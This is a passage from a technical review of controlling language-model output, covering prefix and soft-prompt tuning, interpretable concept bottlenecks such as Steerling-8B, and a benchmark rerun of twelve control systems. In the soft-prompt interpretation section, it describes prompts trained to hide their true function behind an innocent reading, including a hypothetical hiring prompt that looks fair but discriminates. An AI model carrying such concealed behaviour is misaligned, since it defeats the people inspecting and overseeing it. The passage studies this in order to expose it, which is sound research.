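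The same algebra applies to prompt tuning in models such as GPT-2, where each position depends only on earlier ones. The soft prompt comes first, so the text after it can't affect its hidden states, and at every layer it provides the same keys and values whatever the user types. Any such soft prompt therefore has an equivalent prefix. Some prefixes have no equivalent soft prompt, because a prefix can contain combinations of keys and values that the model would never compute from input vectors. Written prompts are more restricted than soft prompts, since their vectors must be the embeddings of real tokens.

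### What a prefix can't change

In the example, the prefix reduced the attention on the two text tokens from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.6 and 0.2, so the ratio stayed at three to one. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves that, in general, a prefix can't change how attention within a layer is divided among the tokens of the text. It can only take attention away from all of them in equal proportion and add a vector that doesn't depend on the text. Fine-tuning can change both the attention pattern and the values.

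A prefix can still alter the attention pattern of the next layer, because that layer receives the changed outputs. Petrov and colleagues simplify the model to two attention layers with nothing between them. If H is the matrix with which the second layer compares tokens, its score for tokens i and j becomes

$$(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,o_i^\top H o_j + (1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\,o_i^\top H v + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,v^\top H o_j + \lambda_i\lambda_j\,v^\top H v$$

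The first term is the original comparison of the two tokens, scaled down. The second and third each compare one of the tokens with the constant v, and the last compares v with itself. Only fine-tuning can change H, which determines how the model compares one token with another.

To see what this means in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of digits and then trained prefixes for various tasks.

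| Target task | What the model had already learned | Accuracy with a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in descending order | Sorting both ways, adding one, adding two | 90% |
| Sort in ascending order, then add one | The same four tasks, but not this combination | 93% |
| Sort in descending order | Only sorting in ascending order | 0% |
| Replace each digit with its count in the list | The same four tasks, none of which involve counting | 1% |

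After fine-tuning, the model that had learned only ascending order scored 85% on descending order. On the counting task, LoRA, which trains small changes to the weights, reached 92% in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%. The prefixes worked when the task required selecting or combining skills the model already had, and failed when it required a new skill.

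The cause isn't a shortage of information in the vectors. Petrov and colleagues also construct a transformer in which a single trained vector can produce any chosen sequence of tokens. But that transformer, unlike ordinary models, only looks up an answer stored in the vector. They say that most of their tests were toy problems, so the failures at sorting and counting don't prove that a large model would fail at any particular task.

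*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. It treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that infers the kind of task from its input. A prompt adds evidence for that inference, but for some tasks no amount of evidence is enough, and the weights must be changed.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that fixed attention patterns explain why prefix-tuning does badly on newer models. They measured attention in large models and found that a prefix changed the patterns considerably, yet performance was still poor. On three classification tests with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, prefix-tuning scored 5.6%, 61.3% and 21.3%, while LoRA scored 36.2%, 90.1% and 67.4%. (Training used only one example per category, so these figures don't tell us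 how a prefix trained on thousands of examples would do.)

They blame λ instead. A long prefix takes so much attention that the model neglects the input, and a long input leaves the prefix with too little. Their alternative takes the prefix out of the competition for attention and adds its effect separately:

$$o' = o + \phi(q)^\top M$$

Here q is the query, φ is a fixed function and M is a trained matrix. This is close to a steering vector that varies with the token. The method scored 45.2%, 92.7% and 71.2% on the same tests. But M can also represent many more changes than a short prefix can, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the problem was due to λ.

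The two explanations are compatible. Petrov and colleagues' proof about relative attention applies within one layer, and their calculation shows that attention patterns change in the next. For controlling attributes, the limit on new skills probably matters less than the effect of length. A model trained on millions of reviews can already write a cheerful one, so the soft prompt only has to select that skill.

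### Prompts for particular attributes

When a soft prompt for positive sentiment is trained on positive film reviews, the loss rewards it for predicting everything about those reviews, including that they are about films. Four methods from 2022 to 2024 try to isolate the attribute, combine it with others, or train with less data.

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, train the prefixes for opposing attributes together. They need texts labelled with each value of the attribute, such as positive and negative reviews. Besides the usual loss, each labelled text x adds a second one, which is lowest when the correct prefix makes the text much more likely than the other prefixes do. If the values are equally common, it is

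$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{p(x \mid P_a)}{\sum_b p(x \mid P_b)}$$

The sum covers all the values, including a. GeDi uses the same fraction to classify text during generation, but here it is used in training. As in GeDi, shared features such as film vocabulary cancel out, so the second loss rewards only what separates the attributes. A variant learns the categories from unlabelled text. Qian and colleagues report that their prefixes controlled sentiment, topic and toxicity in GPT-2 while keeping the text fluent.

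*Tailor*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), trains one soft prompt per attribute, each from text labelled with that attribute alone. To request two attributes, the user puts both prompts in front of the text. In one attention head, the result is

$$o' = (1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,o + \lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2$$

Placing one trained prompt after another worked without further training, but the text became less fluent and the order of the prompts mattered. Each prompt had been trained alone at the start of the input, but now the second came later and could attend to the first. Tailor therefore blocks attention between the prompts and numbers their positions as if each came first. An optional extra prompt, trained to connect pairs, improves the combination further. Yang and colleagues report strong results on 11 single- and multi-attribute tasks with trained parameters equal to 0.08% of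 GPT-2's. Later work on compositional steering tokens trains input vectors specifically to be combined.

Zhang and Song (2022), in *DisCup*, use a classifier to keep a prompt from imitating its training data. The method needs labelled text and a classifier for the attribute, and works as follows:

1. Give the frozen model the beginning of a training text and collect its likeliest next tokens.
2. Have the classifier sort these candidates into those that suit the attribute and those that don't.
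3. Adjust the prompt to make the suitable tokens more likely and the unsuitable ones less likely.

The candidates come from the model's own predictions, so the prompt is less likely to copy the vocabulary of the reviews. Zhang and Song report that a prompt of about ten vectors gives better control than earlier methods.

*Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also trains the prompt with feedback from a classifier, a small language model that judges the attribute. The method needs only a few hundred training examples, and Ajwani and colleagues found that it could steer sentiment, formality and toxic language. Unlike PPLM, it uses the classifier only in training, so generation takes little more compute than it would with a written prompt. However, the prompt can still learn the classifier's mistakes.

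### Looking up the nearest words

The vectors in a soft prompt have the same format as token embeddings, so the simplest way to read the prompt is to look up the vocabulary token closest to each vector. When Lester and colleagues did this, they found that the five tokens nearest a vector were often related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prompts for a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, had many vectors near "science" and "technology". But the words didn't form a readable instruction when put in order.

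Such readings can be entirely misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to do one task while lying close to a text about something else. They added a penalty to the usual loss for the squared distance between the prompt and the embeddings of a chosen text:

$$\mathcal{L}'(P) = \mathcal{L}(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - E(\text{text}) \rVert^2}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

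The experiment used five classification tasks, a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and 62 unrelated texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the prompt's nearest words matched the chosen text with an overlap score of 98 out of 100. On most tasks, the overlap was about 94 or more and accuracy fell by no more than about 2%. One working prompt for classifying news read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, which rated film reviews, read as a line of computer code.

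Khashabi and colleagues also tried prompts close to texts that correctly described the task. These worked no better than prompts close to irrelevant texts, and both lost about 1.5% accuracy on average. With irrelevant texts, the loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

This is possible because many different vectors share a nearest word. Suppose a vocabulary has two words with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the nearest word is the one with the larger dot product. The vectors (1, 0.9) and (8, −6) point in very different directions, but both map to the first word. The lookup discards these differences, but the model can still respond to them, and a deep network can amplify them over many layers.

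These results show that a sensible reading of a soft prompt is no evidence of what the prompt does. A company could sell a prompt for ranking job applications whose nearest words describe a fair procedure, while the prompt makes the model discriminate against a minority. Khashabi and colleagues had to train deliberately for these results, though, so they don't show that every ordinary soft prompt has a false reading.

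### Training prompts to be readable

A developer could avoid the lookup by requiring the prompt to consist of real tokens. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the words of a readable prompt to have the same effect as the vectors and to make sense to a person. Real tokens meet the first condition automatically. For the second, Patel and colleagues added a reward for low perplexity under a larger GPT-2 to an existing method that searches for effective words by trial and error.

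On film-review sentiment, replacing a five-token prompt with one meant to be more readable lowered accuracy from 81% to 71%. The original prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", and the replacement was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". With 15 tokens, accuracy fell from 78% to 69%, and the new prompt mostly repeated "Site", "Manager" and "State". When the search rewarded only low perplexity, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

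The loss of accuracy therefore brought almost no gain in readability, partly because repetition also lowers perplexity. A different measure of readability or a model larger than the small GPT-2 variant used here might do better.

### Translating soft prompts into words

Other researchers leave the soft prompt as it is and ask a model to describe it. InSPEcT, a method from 2024, takes the hidden states that a soft prompt produces at one layer and inserts them at another layer while the same model writes a description of a task. This needs no training, but the result depends heavily on which two layers are chosen. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 1,024 possible pairs of layers, and *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) reports that most of them produce nonsense.

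They trained a translator instead. They took 635 varied language tasks, each with a written instruction, and trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each task. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same Llama model to take the soft prompt as input and write the instruction. They used 539 tasks for training, adding ten paraphrases of each instruction to provide more examples, and tested the translator on the other 96.

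Kongsomjit and colleagues tested whether the translations were more than plausible guesses by using them as ordinary prompts. They scored the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and their translations 0.22, so the translations kept about a third of the performance. InSPEcT's descriptions kept only 13%. The researchers generated ten translations for each task and chose the one that did best on the training examples, so a single translation would probably do worse.

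The translator's errors cause only part of the loss. The original human-written instructions scored only slightly higher than the translations, and on a quarter of the tasks the translation did as well or better. Even a perfect translation of the kind the translator was trained to write would therefore have lost most of the soft prompt's performance. A soft prompt trained on 450 examples can learn details that the instruction leaves out, such as the usual length and format of an answer.

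The translations also worked on GPT-4o mini, a model from a different company, with no loss of performance, although soft prompts don't normally transfer between models. In a separate classification test, a second translator recovered 80% of the category names. For a prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument, it listed all five correct instruments and three incorrect ones (harp, cello and banjo).

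Some errors were much worse. The general translator described a prompt for rating film reviews on a five-point scale as one for identifying invitations and requests to share a post. That description is fluent and specific, and a reader who had only the soft prompt could not tell that it was wrong. The translator might also miss deliberately hidden behaviour, as in the job applications example, because its training data paired every prompt with an honest description.

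Kongsomjit and colleagues also point out that the instructions in that data only state what each task is, so the translator learns to name the task but not to explain how the soft prompt gets the model to do it. It may report that a prompt classifies reviews as positive or negative, but not which features of a review decide the answer. The researchers suggest training on tasks built from known smaller steps, so that the target description could also list those steps.

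## Can hidden states be built from readable concepts?

A translation of a soft prompt can be fluent but wrong because nothing in the prompt's training ties its vectors to words. Researchers have tried to tie hidden states more firmly to readable concepts. Some break a trained model's hidden states into features and then name them. Others train the model with a concept bottleneck, a layer that passes on information as scores for named concepts. A person can inspect and change these scores.

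### Naming features after training

Because a model's concepts outnumber the dimensions of its hidden states, their directions overlap. Researchers separate them with sparse autoencoders, which also supplied the features behind Mancelle-3B's labels. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite each of a frozen model's hidden states as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

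Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature i, and $a_i$ is its activation, which is zero for nearly every feature. A person or a language model names each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. To steer, the user adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the hidden states, as with any steering vector, but doesn't have to collect contrasting examples for each new attribute. The list of features can be very long. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 34 million in one Claude 3 model.

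However, a feature's name describes the texts that activate it, and may not describe how the model uses it. The hidden state (2, 2) equals 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), but it also equals 2 × (1, 1). The autoencoder tends to use the second version because it needs only one feature, but the model may compute with the first. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders with different random starting points find different features, and a finding that random autoencoders match trained ones on some tests of editing a model's behaviour.

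Mack and colleagues avoid this problem by building the sparse features into the model. In their ParityTransformer, each feed-forward network receives only the features that survive a selection step, so the later computation has to use them. They report that these features steer text better than those an autoencoder extracts from an ordinary model. However, their 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss that an ordinary model reached with 3 billion, and they estimate that it needs 8 to 14 times as much training for similar ability. The features also have to be named afterwards, because a fixed formula sets their directions without using labels.

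### Concept bottlenecks and CB-LLMs

A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people name before training. The original version, from 2020, was for classification. It predicts a score for each concept, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. One training loss compares the scores with human labels, and another compares the predicted answer with the correct one. A person can change a score and see how the answer changes.

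Text is harder because no list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. For example, scores that only indicate a positive restaurant review leave out which dish the sentence has just mentioned. Some generative versions therefore add a second, unlabelled channel and penalize it for repeating information already in the named concepts.

In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues applied the bottleneck to text generation with concept bottleneck large language models (CB-LLMs). The model's output depends on units that stand for named concepts, and a user steers it by changing their values. The tests covered one attribute at a time on narrow tasks, such as the sentiment of reviews. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Yelp reviews, CB-LLMs had a classifier-measured score of 0.95 for producing the requested sentiment. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) reports the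 same score from a rerun of the published model.

### How Steerling-8B represents concepts

Guide Labs, a company that sells models of this kind, extended the approach to more than 33,000 concepts. Madsen and colleagues, who work there, report on its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B.

To build a list of concepts, they split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model tag each one with short phrases, which gave 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels, about 33,600 of them for subject matter and only about 80 for tone. A smaller model then labelled all the training text, roughly 11 billion passages.

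To check the names, eight people rated how well candidate names fitted the words typical of a concept's passages. Across 34 concepts, the names on the list averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but incorrect concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts each block of 64 tokens as blanks and fills them in, beginning with the ones it is most confident about, so it doesn't have to write strictly from left to right. Just before the output layer, it splits the hidden state h into three parts:

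$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{supervised}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{discovered}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

The supervised concepts are those on the list. Each has a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. There are about three times as many discovered concepts, which also have scores and vectors, but the model learns them without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any one token.

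The main training loss is for filling in the blanks, and three others shape the concepts. One compares the supervised scores with the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so Madsen and colleagues combine the scores $k_t$ of a passage's blank tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Another loss trains the discovered concepts to account for what the supervised ones leave out, and the last loss penalises overlap between the two groups.

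The output layer is linear, so each part of the hidden state makes a separate contribution to the logit of a word y with output vector $W_y$:

$$\text{logit}_y = k \cdot W_y + u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

where k and u are now the two sums. Take the hidden state (1, 0) from the earlier examples. Suppose the supervised concept "plain language" has a score of 0.2 and the vector (−1, 2), so it contributes (−0.2, 0.4). The discovered concepts contribute (1.1, −0.5) and the residual (0.1, 0.1), which brings the total to (1, 0). For a word with output vector (0, 1), the three contributions are 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1. A reader can therefore see that "plain language" made this word more likely and that the discovered concepts made it less likely.

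### Amplifying and suppressing a concept

To amplify a concept, Steerling-8B's user adds its vector to the hidden states of the blank tokens, at every layer from a chosen one onwards. This is ordinary steering, except that the direction is one of the model's own parameters instead of an estimate from examples. If $e_c$ is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, the strength is

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\,(e_c \cdot W_y)}$$

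The denominator is the largest direct effect that a unit step along $e_c$ has on any word's logit. A single τ therefore gives comparable strengths for all concepts, without a separate search for each.

To suppress a concept, the user subtracts the vector and also lowers the logits of the words it favours:

$$\text{logit}_y \leftarrow \text{logit}_y - s\,\max(0,\; e_c \cdot W_y)$$

Without the max function, words that point away from the concept would become more likely. When Madsen and colleagues left the function out while suppressing a concept for publishing, they boosted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

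They tested amplification on 72 random concepts. A language model gave each text two grades from 0 to 2, one for the concept's presence and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average grades, so it isn't comparable with the AxBench scores in earlier sections, which combine three grades.

| Model and control | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no control | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
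| Pretrained, prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the pretrained model, steering made the concept more prominent than a prompt did but lowered the quality of the text. For about a third of the concepts, the concept's score stayed near zero no matter how strongly the researchers added its vector. They attribute this to the model never having encountered an added vector during training.

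They therefore included steering in the next stage of training. Over four short phases, they added concept vectors at tokens that expressed the concept and used two new losses, one to raise the concept's score at those tokens and the other to raise the probability of words typical of the concept. In a smaller trial with and without these phases, the phases mainly improved quality, from 0.99 to 1.14, while the concept grade rose only from 1.21 to 1.24. The rest of the additional training probably accounts for most of the stronger concept expression.

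The final score of 1.15 isn't directly comparable to the prompt's 1.16 because the prompt was tested on the earlier model, and further training may have improved the model's response to prompts as well. The averages also hide uneven results. The combined score was 0.96 when Madsen and colleagues calculated it for each text before averaging.

### What the bottleneck costs

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks before instruction tuning. Six older open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of about 58%. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparison models had a mean of about 45%. Its score was thus about a tenth below the other models' mean before instruction tuning and about a quarter below it afterward. The models also differ in data and training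 methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data. As compute increased, loss fell at least as fast with the module as without it, and they conclude that making models interpretable doesn't harm performance more as they grow. The faster fall is partly an artefact, because the module handicapped the smallest models. It made up 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

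### Do the concepts cause the output?

A concept loss rewards a model for recognising concepts, whether or not it uses them to choose words. A model could score "sports" correctly in every passage and still pass the information it needs to choose them through the residual. It would look interpretable, even though its concept scores would describe the text without influencing it.

The exact split of each logit doesn't answer this objection. The residual is defined as h minus the two concept sums, so the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are. If someone swapped the vectors for "sports" and "law", the residual would change to compensate and the output would stay the same. Madsen and colleagues discourage the model from relying on the residual by randomly dropping parts of it during training. They also tried removing it entirely, but kept it because the model lost too much ability.

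They also measure how much the concepts contribute to each prediction:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|k \cdot W_y| + |u \cdot W_y|}{|k \cdot W_y| + |u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

The figure was 88% before instruction tuning and 89% after. The formula counts both supervised concepts and discovered ones, which had no names during training. It also does not account for contributions that cancel each other. In the worked example, the result is (0.4 + 0.5) / (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 90%, although "plain language" supplies only 40% and the discovered concepts more than cancel it. The percentage can therefore be high even when the named concepts play a small role.

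The concept loss of 0.002 is weaker evidence still, because it is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. In a test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

The vectors themselves are better evidence. A language model rated how well the words each supervised vector favours match its concept's name, and the pretrained model's vectors averaged 3.73 out of 5. No loss had directly linked the vectors to those words, so the names seem to describe the vectors reasonably well.

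Yet the same pretrained model failed to respond to about a third of the concepts. Its concept loss, contribution and word ratings were close to those of the later version that steered better, so these measures could not be used to tell whether a concept worked as a control. The later training taught the model to respond to added vectors, which makes them more useful for steering but doesn't show that the concepts drive the text without steering.

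The report gives evidence that many concept vectors are sensible and usable controls. One could test whether they cause ordinary output by removing a single concept's contribution, holding the residual fixed, and comparing the effect with that of removing a random vector of the same size. The section on medicine and education covers a clinical triage test of Steerling-8B that addresses this question in a practical setting.

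### Satisfying the classifiers without controlling the text

Bing and Shao found a clear case of the gap between concept scores and text in a concept bottleneck of their own. Their model has three parts. An encoder turns a review into a concept code, with 32 numbers for each attribute and a classifier that predicts the attribute from them. An injector uses the code z to rescale and shift the generator's hidden states at each layer:

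$$h' = (1 + s(z)) \odot h + b(z)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The generator, a language model with small trained changes to its weights, learns to reproduce the review.

When generating text, the program has no review to encode, so it must produce a code from the requested labels alone. The obvious method is classifier inversion, which adjusts the code by gradient descent until the model's own classifiers predict those labels. Bing and Shao compared it with a label-conditioned prior, a small network that predicts the usual code for a set of labels.

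Their main test used restaurant reviews with four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, one of five cuisines, and tense. Guessing gives an average accuracy of 42.5%. On four trained models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, inversion scored between 41% and 47%, and the prior scored between 55% and 76%.

The optimiser found codes that the classifiers accepted, but the resulting text was useless. One request for a negative review of a bar produced the words "class" and "kids" over and over. A language model judged 20 texts from each method and rated all of the prior's as fluent and none of inversion's. Accuracy stayed below 47% even with up to 1,000 optimisation steps and a range of step sizes.

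However, the headline range for inversion comes from tests on combinations of labels that appeared in training, while the prior's comes from a test on one combination that didn't. Bing and Shao chose different tests because the outside classifiers that scored the text tended to label garbled writing as negative, male and present tense. The unseen combination had all three labels, so inversion with the Llama model averaged a misleading 64% on that test.

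A second test held out half of the 40 combinations and compared both methods on the unseen half. The prior scored 7 to 19 percentage points higher than inversion on the three models reported. Inversion scored 48% to 53%, which is above chance, but these scores probably don't reflect control either. With Llama, it scored 50.8% on the unseen half and 34.5% on the seen half, which average to almost exactly chance. One would expect this if the classifiers' default answers happened to suit one half better.

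Classifier scores can be badly misleading, as a single-attribute test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 shows. Inversion scored 92% for sentiment with the classifier used for CB-LLMs, although its text was broken, with a perplexity of 432. The score was high because the classifier labeled most of the broken text positive. With a different sentiment classifier, inversion scored 50%, which is chance. The prior scored 96% with the CB-LLMs classifier, slightly above the 95% for CB-LLMs itself.

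### Why the optimised codes fail

Inversion fails because it produces codes unlike those the generator was trained on. Suppose a classifier for positive sentiment applies the logistic function to a single number z, and training reviews have values of z between −2 and 2. The probability is 0.88 at z = 2, 0.993 at z = 5 and 0.99995 at z = 10. The loss keeps falling as z grows, so the optimiser keeps increasing z, but the generator was trained only on values up to 2. PPLM's fluency safeguards limit this drift, while bare inversion has no comparable safeguards.

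Bing and Shao measured the drift directly. They averaged the codes of 4,000 training reviews and calculated how far other codes lay from that average, relative to the usual spread. The distance was about 1.0 for an ordinary encoded review, 0.5 to 0.6 for the prior's codes, and 3.3 to 3.7 for the optimised codes. The optimised codes were therefore 3 to 7 times as far from the average as codes that worked. The gap was similar when they measured the distance to the ten nearest training codes.

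The injector then amplified the problem. In the Llama model, the change it made was 3.3 times as large as the hidden state at the first layer and 85 times as large at the last. In the smallest GPT-2, the changes were only 2.7 times as large as those from an encoded review, yet control still failed. Distance from the training codes explains the failure better than the size of the changes does. Bing and Shao don't know why that size differs so much between the models.

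If distance is the cause, keeping the codes closer should help. Bing and Shao tested this by adding a penalty to the inversion loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classifier loss} + \beta\,\operatorname{mean}_i\left(\frac{z_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of each number over the training codes. The table compares the methods on combinations seen in training.

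| How the program gets the code | GPT-2, 124M | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Inversion with distance penalty | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Inversion with a separate target for each label | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| Label-conditioned prior | 67.7% | 81.7% |

The penalty raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points, and on GPT-2 it cut perplexity from about 130 to about 20. A version that applied only beyond two standard deviations still raised accuracy by about 9 points, so the benefit doesn't come merely from pulling every code towards the average. These experiments are strong evidence for the explanation because they changed only the inversion loss. But staying near the training codes isn't enough to match the prior, since even with the best penalty, inversion was 7 points behind it on GPT-2 and 29 points behind on Llama.

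### Predicting the usual code

The prior is a network with one hidden layer that trains in under a minute. It learns to predict the encoder's code for each training review from the review's labels, minimizing squared error. This makes it learn the average code for each combination of labels. For example, if three reviews with the same labels had codes of 1, 3 and 8, the best prediction for all three would be 4.

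An average works better than the code of a real review because a real code also contains that review's quirks. In the medium-sized GPT-2, codes varied more between reviews with the same labels (standard deviation 0.43) than between the averages for different combinations of labels (0.33). Bing and Shao confirmed the effect on the smallest GPT-2 by averaging the codes of real reviews. Using the code of one review gave 61.5% accuracy, while averaging the codes of 256 gave 68.1%, almost the same as the prior.

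For a combination that never appeared in training, the network has to estimate the average from what it learned about each attribute. It had some success, scoring 3 to 10 points higher than the code of the most similar combination from training.

Steerling-8B and this smaller model both failed because they received internal changes that were absent from their training. Madsen and colleagues addressed this by training the model on such changes, while Bing and Shao chose changes that resemble the training codes. Bing and Shao's method takes far less compute, but it requires labelled examples of every attribute value, and the bottleneck was still less accurate than control codes in the style of CTRL. On the medium-sized GPT-2, the bottleneck with the prior reached 61.5% on the single unseen combination and 59.5% when half the combinations were unseen, while the control codes reached 68.3% and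 65.3%.

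## Which methods control best when tested alike?

Bing and Shao could compare their bottleneck with control codes because they ran both on the same model and the same reviews. Published scores can rarely be compared this way because each group chooses its own prompts, classifier and base model. Lorandi and Belz point to three sentiment methods, each tested with different prompts and a different classifier. They therefore reran 12 existing systems on shared prompts and scored all the texts the same way.

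### Twelve systems on the same prompts

In September 2023 they searched a large archive of language-processing papers and found 110 that introduced a new model or control method. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or keywords, and ten came with working code and a trained model. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others, then added two well-known systems from outside the archive and two instruction-trained models controlled with a written prompt. The comparison therefore shows the field as of 2023 and includes no fixed steering vectors.

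Each system continued 7,231 opening texts three times for each attribute value, using a different random seed each time. For sentiment, that makes about 43,000 texts per table row. Three classifiers labelled every text, and the table gives the average share of texts that matched the request. The times are for sentiment, except CTRL's, which is for topic.

| System | Type of control | Sentiment | Topic | Seconds per text | Memory (GB) |
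|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Trained prefix | 92.6% | 84.3% | 0.35 | 6.6 |
| DisCup | Soft prompt | 91.5% | – | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| GeDi | Reweighted output | 91.2% | 84.0% | 2.84 | 9.4 |
| LLaMa2 70B | Written prompt | 90.7% | 55.6% | 1.91 | 138 |
| Falcon 40B | Written prompt | 79.8% | 45.9% | 1.37 | 84 |
| PPLM | Classifier feedback | 73.8% | 72.1% | 37.42 | 1.5 |
| BOLT | Trained changes to logits | 63.6% | – | 22.80 | 3.7 |
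| CAT-PAW | Reweighted output | 61.1% | 62.0% | 14.69 | 3.0 |
| DExperts | Reweighted output | 50.4% | – | 0.19 | 9.2 |
| CTRL | Control codes | – | 40.6% | 1.93 | 14.4 |
| Guessing | | 50% | 25% | | |

The top four systems for sentiment are within two percentage points of each other, and their order depends on how the three classifiers' results are combined. If each text is judged by majority vote instead of averaging the classifiers' scores, GeDi moves from third place to first, with 97.4%, and Prior CTG drops to third. One classifier missed more than a quarter of the positive reviews in a test on real Yelp data, so it probably also rejected some of GeDi's positive texts. Such errors lower GeDi's average but don't change the majority vote when the other two classifiers are correct.

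The two leading systems, Prior CTG and DisCup, use soft prompts. Prior CTG also learns to convert its prefix vectors into a simpler space, where a point that matches the requested attributes is easier to find. Both systems run on versions of GPT-2 with less than a billion parameters, yet they matched a prompted model with 70 billion. For a broad attribute with only two values and plenty of labelled text, a trained prompt on a small model can evidently replace a written prompt on a much larger one.

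The times are less comparable than the accuracies because Lorandi and Belz kept each system's original settings, including the maximum length. DisCup and DExperts wrote at most 20 tokens, Prior CTG and PPLM 50, and GeDi and the prompted models 100. If the texts reached those limits, GeDi and DisCup took about the same time per token. PPLM was still much slower, taking 13 times as long as GeDi with half the token limit.

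### Why DExperts scored no better than chance

On one of the four sets of prompts, DExperts scored 50.5%, although Liu and colleagues, who developed it, had reported 95.4% on the same set. The most likely reason is the setting α = 0, which Lorandi and Belz list for DExperts in their appendix. α is the strength of the control, so at 0 the expert and anti-expert have no effect, and the text comes from the unmodified GPT-2. Liu and colleagues had used α = 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text.

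The score itself supports this explanation. Suppose that the unmodified model writes positive text with probability p. Its accuracy is then p when the request is for positive text and 1 − p when it is for negative text, which gives an average of

$$\frac{p + (1 - p)}{2} = 0.5$$

whatever p is. The appendix could contain a misprint, but a working control would be unlikely to land so close to 50%. The result therefore tells us nothing about how well DExperts controls sentiment.

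A system called Multi CTG probably had a similar problem. When the request named both a sentiment and one of four topics, it got the sentiment right in 50.1% of texts, the topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The cause isn't clear from the published settings.

Several topic scores are also hard to compare. PPLM and CAT-PAW had word lists for only one of the four topics, science and technology, which was the easiest topic for every system. Their scores apparently come from that topic alone, while GeDi and Prior CTG were tested on all four. CTRL had no code for world news, and its closest code to sport was "Fitness", so it could follow its code correctly and still fail the test.

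The prompted models had a different disadvantage. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted into world, sport, business, and science and technology. GeDi and Prior CTG used the same four categories. The prompt called for a text with a "World" topic but didn't explain that this meant international news. LLaMa2's 55.6% may therefore partly reflect whether it interpreted "World" as intended.

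Adding two examples to the prompt lowered LLaMa2's sentiment accuracy from 90.7% to 82.1%, but the study doesn't show that adding examples is harmful, because for most of the opening texts neither example expressed a clear sentiment. The positive example was a sentence about tectonic activity on the Moon, and the negative one compared the sizes of two sails.

### Two attributes, keywords and published scores

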